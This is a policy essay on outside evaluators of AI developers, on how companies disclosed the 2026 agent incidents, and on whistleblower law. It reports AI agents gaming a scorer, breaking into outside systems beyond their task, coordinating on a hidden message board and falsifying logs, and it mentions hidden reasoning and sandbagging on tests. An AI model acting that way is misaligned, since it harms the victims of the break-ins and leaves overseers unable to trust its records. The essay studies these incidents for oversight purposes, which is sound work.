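An evaluator may not need the whole design. Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and they can do some computation between tokens without showing it. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model didn't do an especially large amount of this hidden computation and had no other way to reason at length without showing it. A developer can answer such questions without revealing the full design. But Anthropic's first answer about training pressure turned out to be unreliable, so someone outside the company has to be able to check the answers.

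An evaluator could do part of that check by forbidding the model to write any reasoning and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. If a new model solves much harder problems this way than the last one did, it can do more thinking that monitors can't read. The test can miss some hidden ability, particularly if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, so the design would still matter after a reassuring result.

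The public should know whether monitors can see less of the model's reasoning than before, but it doesn't need to know how the model works. A company could disclose this in one sentence and reveal very little to its competitors.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer chose it?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant that close to a client might have to step aside. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't tell its regulator to leave, which weakens Anthropic's comparison of its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks.

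METR relies on donations and says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR easily meets the financial part, but the operational part is less clear because METR can't assess Anthropic's internal models unless Anthropic gives it access.

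METR does criticise its hosts. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Its finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration came in November, weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public, and an evaluator serving the company's interests would have been very unlikely to release it then.

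METR agreed with Anthropic in both October 2025 and November 2026 that catastrophic risk was low, so neither review shows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep running. Anthropic could end METR's access or choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders notice if the new evaluator was more lenient, so heavy redaction is a problem for independence too. It would be better still for a regulator to choose the evaluator or guarantee its access. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor.

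### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in comments collected by Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would rather have the arrangement than not, but expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with documents.

METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of what a small team can do. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks (27.5 person-weeks) answering a few related questions, and held about 15 interviews. At that rate, six people working 46 weeks a year could complete about ten such projects if they did nothing else. This may be enough for the biggest questions about risk, but it leaves no time to read every flagged problem.

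Suppose the team reads a random 5% of the company's internal safety reports. If 20 reports describe the same fault, the team has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one report describes it, the chance is 5%. A small team is therefore much more likely to find a widespread problem than the single report that an executive has ignored.

Hiring more people will take time. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to find enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Some protections companies have discussed would make the shortage worse. One would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators work,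 which might also discourage staff from speaking frankly to them. METR has asked for private interviews instead.

### Concerns that the company has left unresolved

The evaluators' right to publish could help with an unresolved concern, but only if they hear about it. Since Anthropic can't veto findings on its incidents and practices, METR could presumably reveal that the company had ignored a serious warning. Reuters mentions no deadline after which Anthropic must tell METR about such a warning, and no duty for METR to act on one. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI covers alignment tests, not employees' warnings.

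METR came close to asking for this information in 2025, when it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about Anthropic's sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework related to sabotage. This answer was narrower than the question, because an employee who thought the report too optimistic might have complained without alleging that anyone had broken the framework.

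An agreement could close this gap without giving evaluators more trade secrets. The developer would notify the evaluator within one business day whenever a serious flagged problem passed its deadline without a decision, much as under the supplier policy. The evaluator could then read the file and speak privately to the person who reported the problem. If the developer still had not decided after 30 days, the evaluator could publish the date of the report, the kind of harm it concerned and the fact that it was unresolved. The developer could not redact those three facts, but it could redact the attack method, the customer's name and the model's design. If it refused to hand over the file, the evaluator could publish the refusal too.

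## How did AI companies disclose the agent incidents of 2026?

Notifying an evaluator about a stalled report helps only if someone at the company has noticed the problem. In the agent incidents of 2026, noticing could take weeks. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and Google confirmed an incident in one of its own tests. The people who ran the affected systems often had to wait for the developer to notice the incident and tell them.

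The table dates a company's knowledge from when it connected the incident to its own models.

| Event | Company knew | Told those affected | Told a government | Published | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from May | 20 July | Unknown | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
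| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 September | Reuters |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Incident in a Google test, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |

### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face published a security notice on 16 July and said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not who was running it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in a test of its models' hacking ability, and the next day they found Hugging Face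 login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. It disclosed the incident quickly once it knew, but by then nine days had passed since the attack began.

Details of the Hugging Face breach became public in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). By the end of the month, it had found that the agents had reached more outside services than it first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)). The public did not learn that OpenAI had missed several warning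 signs until the technical report of 26 August (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

To change its passwords, Hugging Face didn't need to know that staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. But members of Congress were already proposing new laws in July without knowing this.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent going online when it should not have and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents in a hacking test and noticed a message board, but the person on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

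On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of a software store inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it. The next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or appreciate why it mattered.

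In this case, the June alert comes closest to a flagged problem that internal oversight left unresolved. Someone raised the problem, it was investigated and a decision was made, but OpenAI's report gives no reason for the decision. If nobody gave one at the time, the problem was unresolved. In July, the staff repaired the software but didn't address the agents' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions.

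JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within a day, probably because security teams have a routine for reporting such flaws. OpenAI has since said that misbehaving agents don't always fit its usual incident categories. It says it is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides what to do.

There is no public evidence that anyone wanted to warn outsiders in June and was refused. Last-resort disclosure depends on someone understanding the danger, but according to OpenAI, several people each saw part of it. A rule requiring every such alert to go to the head of research would probably have helped more than a right to go to a regulator.

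Senator Josh Hawley judged OpenAI more harshly. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he wrote that the company had let its agents keep working for weeks after it learned of "rogue behavior", which he called "reckless". That is a fair criticism of the organisation, which is responsible for getting warnings to the right people, but it doesn't establish that any executive understood the danger and ignored it.

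### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

OpenAI described the attack as a by-product of agents trying to solve their tests. METR reported more specifically that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also quoted agents that had recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it regardless.

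The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of it small-scale. This is a serious problem for any later disclosure because the transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

The investigators had good access in some respects. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and talked in some depth with nine researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. METR estimated that the transcripts it ended up with covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

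However, the investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. According to The Decoder, this fell short of METR's own standard for a thorough investigation, which would ideally also include tests where a developer removes parts of the training data to see whether they caused the behaviour. Nobody ran such tests for METR's investigation, which did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

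The transcripts were also difficult to review because many ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR caught some of the model's errors and expected that it had missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, although most of the agents ran on the other model.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stood by its findings, but a reader can reasonably wonder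 how the report would have differed without that worry.

The most important limit on METR's review was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence METR read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI. To check it, someone would have to ask the staff on call on 27 June what they saw, whom they told, and why they let the test continue.

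The Associated Press (2026) reported that one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

### Four weeks before an email to Australia

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search through billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

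The email was sent 83 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Under the timetable in the supplier example, which allows two days to warn a victim, the email would have gone out by 14 August.

OpenAI's Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Altman could also have told the government about the portal in person then if he already knew about it; otherwise, a warning had again failed to reach the top of the company.

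The email went to an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and several national cyber and AI bodies didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived, so the government also added to the delay.

OpenAI's wording may have made matters worse. The email reported a "security vulnerability" in the portal. It also said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files, that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records, and that the company could provide evidence. But an agency told of a flaw naturally starts by checking whether the flaw exists. If the first line had said "our AI agent broke into your server on 19 June", staff might have called a senior official first.

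Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him adding that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

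Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, this incident was on record inside OpenAI for weeks before the victim heard about it. Kwon's explanation suggests that people kept investigating and nobody set a date for warning the victim. The documents don't show whether any employee pressed for an earlier warning.

### The German wiki, Anthropic and Google

In early September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but that doesn't address the allegation about executives.

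If the employees' account is true, the wiki incident is the only one of the five in which insiders are known to have understood a problem, met resistance and gone outside the company. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared, so their disclosure had an effect. But the account is anonymous, and it doesn't establish whether the employees had first tried OpenAI's safety committee or its whistleblowing channel. One case is not enough to show when going to the press works better than reporting to a regulator.

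OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Reuters journalist Satter that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain some uncertainty about what to publish, but it is a poor reason for not telling the owner of a website that agents have taken it over. OpenAI promised to share a reporting framework within weeks (MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026)).

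Anthropic is the only company in the table that went public before a victim, a government or a journalist did. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A mistake in setting up the tests caused the break-ins. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a similar mistake in tests that the Israeli firm Irregular ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because the setup was faulty, the break-ins probably went unnoticed at first, but without knowing when Anthropic learned of them, nobody can calculate how long it waited to disclose them.

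Outside testers found some of the incidents. OpenAI says that Britain's AI Security Institute detected one involving its models on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Irregular told OpenAI about another the next day. When an outside group runs the test, it has the logs too, so an incident is less likely to stay hidden if the developer stalls.

Google confirmed its May incident in September, after press reports. It has not said when it learned of the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it discovered the problem late or decided not to disclose it.

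### Did the law require any of this?

None of the AI reporting laws required a public announcement. The attack on Hugging Face came closest to requiring a confidential report. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify their records, which might meet California's definition of dangerous deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that this didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might also have had to report to the European AI Office if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach by a model that OpenAI sells in Europe. Neither rule would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

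Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, though its government was considering one. The government was also examining whether the break-in had violated Australian law. No injuries have been reported from the wiki incident or Anthropic's three break-ins, so California probably didn't require reports unless a model had deceived its developer. Google's case can't be judged without more facts. Contracts or ordinary data protection rules may have created other duties in any of these cases.

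### What the disclosures changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, a day before it told the public. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack. The discovery of the break-in is enough to explain both steps. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure when it paused training for two weeks in August, but it also had many technical reasons to stop, so it is hard to tell how much the publicity contributed.

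The searches of old records are easier to trace to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI found the Australian break-ins while reviewing training incidents after that attack, and extended the review to agent activity going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of agent misbehaviour. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and told the inquiry that it had found no similar break-ins at Australian government websites.

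Henrys reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Senator Mark Warner had called for government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's announcement. Within days of the announcement, House members proposed one bill that would let officials order a shutdown of dangerous models and another that would require security audits. The incident was a strong argument for both bills, but the members may have started work on them earlier.

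Hawley's investigation is more clearly a result of disclosure, because his September letter relied on what OpenAI and METR had published. A lawsuit that a legal advocacy group filed on 29 September is too. It asks a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hugging Face had the server's address, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. But Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered its break-in without OpenAI's email. Australia's taskforce and its review of the breach therefore probably exist because of that disclosure. The case added support for the government's plan for an AI safety law in 2027, but ministers had begun work on AI oversight before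 they knew about the breach.

OpenAI has also changed how it treats victims, at least once. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. He said it had reported a later break-in to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and credited new real-time monitoring. That is much faster than the earlier four weeks, although OpenAI knew by then that Australian politicians were watching closely.

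METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Altman had declined to attend. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) argues that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he urged companies and the federal government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Several senators agreed. Hawley focused on making developers pay for the damage their agents cause, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

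Hawley's approach would give companies another reason to say nothing about a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed. If Congress adopts this approach, it should also require developers to tell victims promptly and set a separate penalty for concealing a break-in.

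## What happens to employees who take a concern outside?

The OpenAI employees who said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki did not give their names. Several people who criticised AI companies openly, or whose employers suspected them of sharing too much, have lost their jobs or put large sums of money at risk. Legal protection depends on an employee's job, what they report and whom they tell.

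### The disputes of 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned unless he signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Such a promise is broader than a confidentiality agreement, because Kokotajlo could have broken it by calling a launch reckless even if he cited only facts already published in newspapers.

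Another former researcher, Todor Markov, said in an affidavit supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that people leaving the company had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep their equity. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* also reports that Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but that documents with his signature later surfaced.

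In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the signatories complained that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't take earned money from people who criticise.
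- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request covers disclosure as a last resort. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one, but wanted them to be free to go public as long as it did not.

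Two months before the letter, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had asked three outside researchers for feedback on a safety brainstorming document, after checking it for anything sensitive. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time. If his account is right, he and the company disagreed about whether a document is still confidential after its author removes what he considers sensitive.

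In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley joined the calls for OpenAI to prove that it wasn't silencing staff, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and California passed its own protections a year later. These changes partly met the first two requests but did much less for the other two, because an internal complaints procedure doesn't tell employees when they may consult an outsider.

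Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. The company holds most of the evidence about its own motives, and it can have both legitimate and retaliatory reasons for dismissing someone.

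### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. The account below comes mostly from The Wall Street Journal.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt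 about it.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

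On 1 September The Information published its story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

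### What each side says

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI answered on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The statement addressed the letter's recommendations but few of its factual claims, so the table also includes what each side told reporters.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
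|---|---|---|
| What did they share? | Nothing confidential. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. | "Sensitive information", which it has not described |
| With whom? | Korbak spoke to METR and Greenblatt. Balesni spoke to Greenblatt and others about a cross-company agreement. | Its public statements name no recipient. The Journal's sources said it was an outside AI safety organisation. |
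| By which channel? | Korbak used OpenAI's Slack and Signal, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. | It had not approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. |
| With what permission? | Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had authorisation and kept his managers informed. | They acted "outside established company procedures". |
| Why could Wang read an executive's email? | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. | It had no problem with the access itself. |
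| Did they leak to The Information? | No | The 9 October statement doesn't mention this leak. |
| Why did they lose their jobs? | Balesni blames their putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. | They broke clear policies. Raising concerns had nothing to do with it. |

OpenAI has described the misconduct in several ways. Its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, was about mishandling information. A version in Engadget also mentioned "accessing" it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR. But Korbak says his communication with METR was the only reason anyone gave him. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that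 OpenAI also said the three had each broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

These descriptions don't contradict one another, but none identifies a document, a date or a rule. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy and can protect the people who leave as well as the company. But the policy doesn't explain why, as the three tell it, OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, because it could have done so without telling anyone else.

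The researchers' account has gaps too. Permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt may not have covered sending him a copy, and permission to send a copy wouldn't have settled whether they could use Signal to send it. Disappearing messages do limit the damage if someone steals a phone, as Korbak says, but they also destroy the record that could have shown he shared nothing confidential. A company can reasonably want a record of what its staff tell an outside investigator.

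Nobody outside OpenAI has seen proof that the three shared confidential information, or that OpenAI punished them for their views. The most useful evidence would be the written policy that applied in August, the exact authorisation Balesni received, and any surviving messages. What happened to the other employees the security team questioned also matters, because if some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, Signal would look like a pretext for dismissing the three.

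### Were they whistleblowers?

Twenty members of Congress have called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The three say they raised their concerns about model designs internally, talked to outsiders as part of their jobs, and disclosed nothing confidential. If that is true, they did not take an unresolved problem outside the company, and the case is as much about unclear rules for contact with outsiders as about whistleblowing.

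The two sides disagree about how clear the rules were. Korbak and colleagues write that nobody at OpenAI had handled an investigation like the Hugging Face one before, and that the company was making up its policies "in real time". OpenAI calls the same policies clear. It also says it will continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It presumably doesn't think these were good-faith mistakes, but it hasn't said why.

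An outside investigator needs quick, informal answers, and the company needs to control what information it shares. If METR wants to know why some transcripts are missing, it could lose days of a short visit while its contact waits for a lawyer to approve each message. The company could meet both needs by giving each contact a written list of permitted subjects and recipients, a messaging channel that keeps records, and a named person who settles unclear cases the same day. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. They would also protect the company, because an employee who broke them could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

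The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether they are doing the same thing, so the safest response is to stop talking to outsiders altogether.

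### What has happened since

On 29 October the twenty members of Congress, all House Democrats, wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

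The lawmakers also raised an older warning, citing a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If accurate, this is a much clearer case of managers overriding a warning than the June alert, whose importance OpenAI says its leaders didn't understand. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

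House Democrats were in the minority in October and could not force OpenAI to answer. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so their committees can issue subpoenas from January. California's lawsuit could also bring out internal documents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of "safety and accountability" (ITPro).

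OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, announced on 16 November, contain some of the clearer rules that Korbak wanted. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list and can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

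The rule on publication is reasonable, since an employee's casual remark shouldn't be treated as a finding. The approved list is harder to defend for safety concerns. An engineer who isn't on it can't privately ask Apollo whether an incomplete log is dangerous, because the company will hear about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's Slack. The assessors are therefore unlikely to come across a worried employee by chance.

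The three former researchers think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, according to thezvi. OpenAI could fix the worst of this with one exception that lets any employee contact an assessor about a safety concern without telling the company.

### Resigning in public

Some employees resign before they speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in late August and resigned publicly days later. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. In September 2026 NDTV reported that he had left before his equity vested.

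In February another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". He was one of at least four senior people to leave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

A resignation can show how seriously someone who knows the technology takes a risk. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and equity, so people have more reason to believe the warning than if the same person had made it in an interview while keeping the job. Coxon's resignation probably had some effect. After it, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of "pacing", or slowing development so that safety research can keep up. The Hugging Face attack had already put them under pressure, though, so the resignation was not the only cause.

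Confidentiality agreements normally still prevent employees from revealing company secrets after they resign. Former employees can explain their opinions, describe the culture in general terms and discuss anything already public, but they usually can't publish the log that worried them. Saying that they no longer trust the company may start a debate, but that statement wouldn't let a supplier know to change its password. They also lose access to new evidence and any say in the next decision.

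Resignation is therefore a better choice for someone who objects to the company's whole direction than for someone who has found a particular fault. The engineer with the incomplete log should report it to a regulator before leaving, while still able to access the evidence. SB 53 refers only to employees, so the engineer may also have weaker protection after resigning.

Employees can also speak out as a group without resigning. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a letter calling for slower development. A company can't easily dismiss that many people, but a letter that so many can agree on is unlikely to describe a specific fault.

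### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for making a report or use a contract to stop them from making one. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's rules for frontier developers. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees in other jobs can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if they report a violation of the law.

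**Article 87 of the EU AI Act** extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. But they must reasonably believe that what they report is a breach, so they may not be protected if they report a danger that breaks no rule.

The **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would create federal protection in the United States. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, its sponsors will have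 to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The last of these matters most when a company has stalled on a concern, because an employee could report the stalling without showing that anyone had broken a law.

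In this example, the engineer works in San Francisco, maintains the company's agents, and has no formal responsibility for risk. The engineer tells three people the same thing: "One of our agents switched off its own recorder. The company has known for six weeks, and the agent is still running." In the European column, the engineer works in the company's Paris office instead.

| Who hears it | SB 53 and California's general law | Article 87 | Proposed federal act |
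|---|---|---|---|
| An independent evaluator | Not protected | Normally not protected, unless the company has made the evaluator its official reporting channel | Probably not protected |
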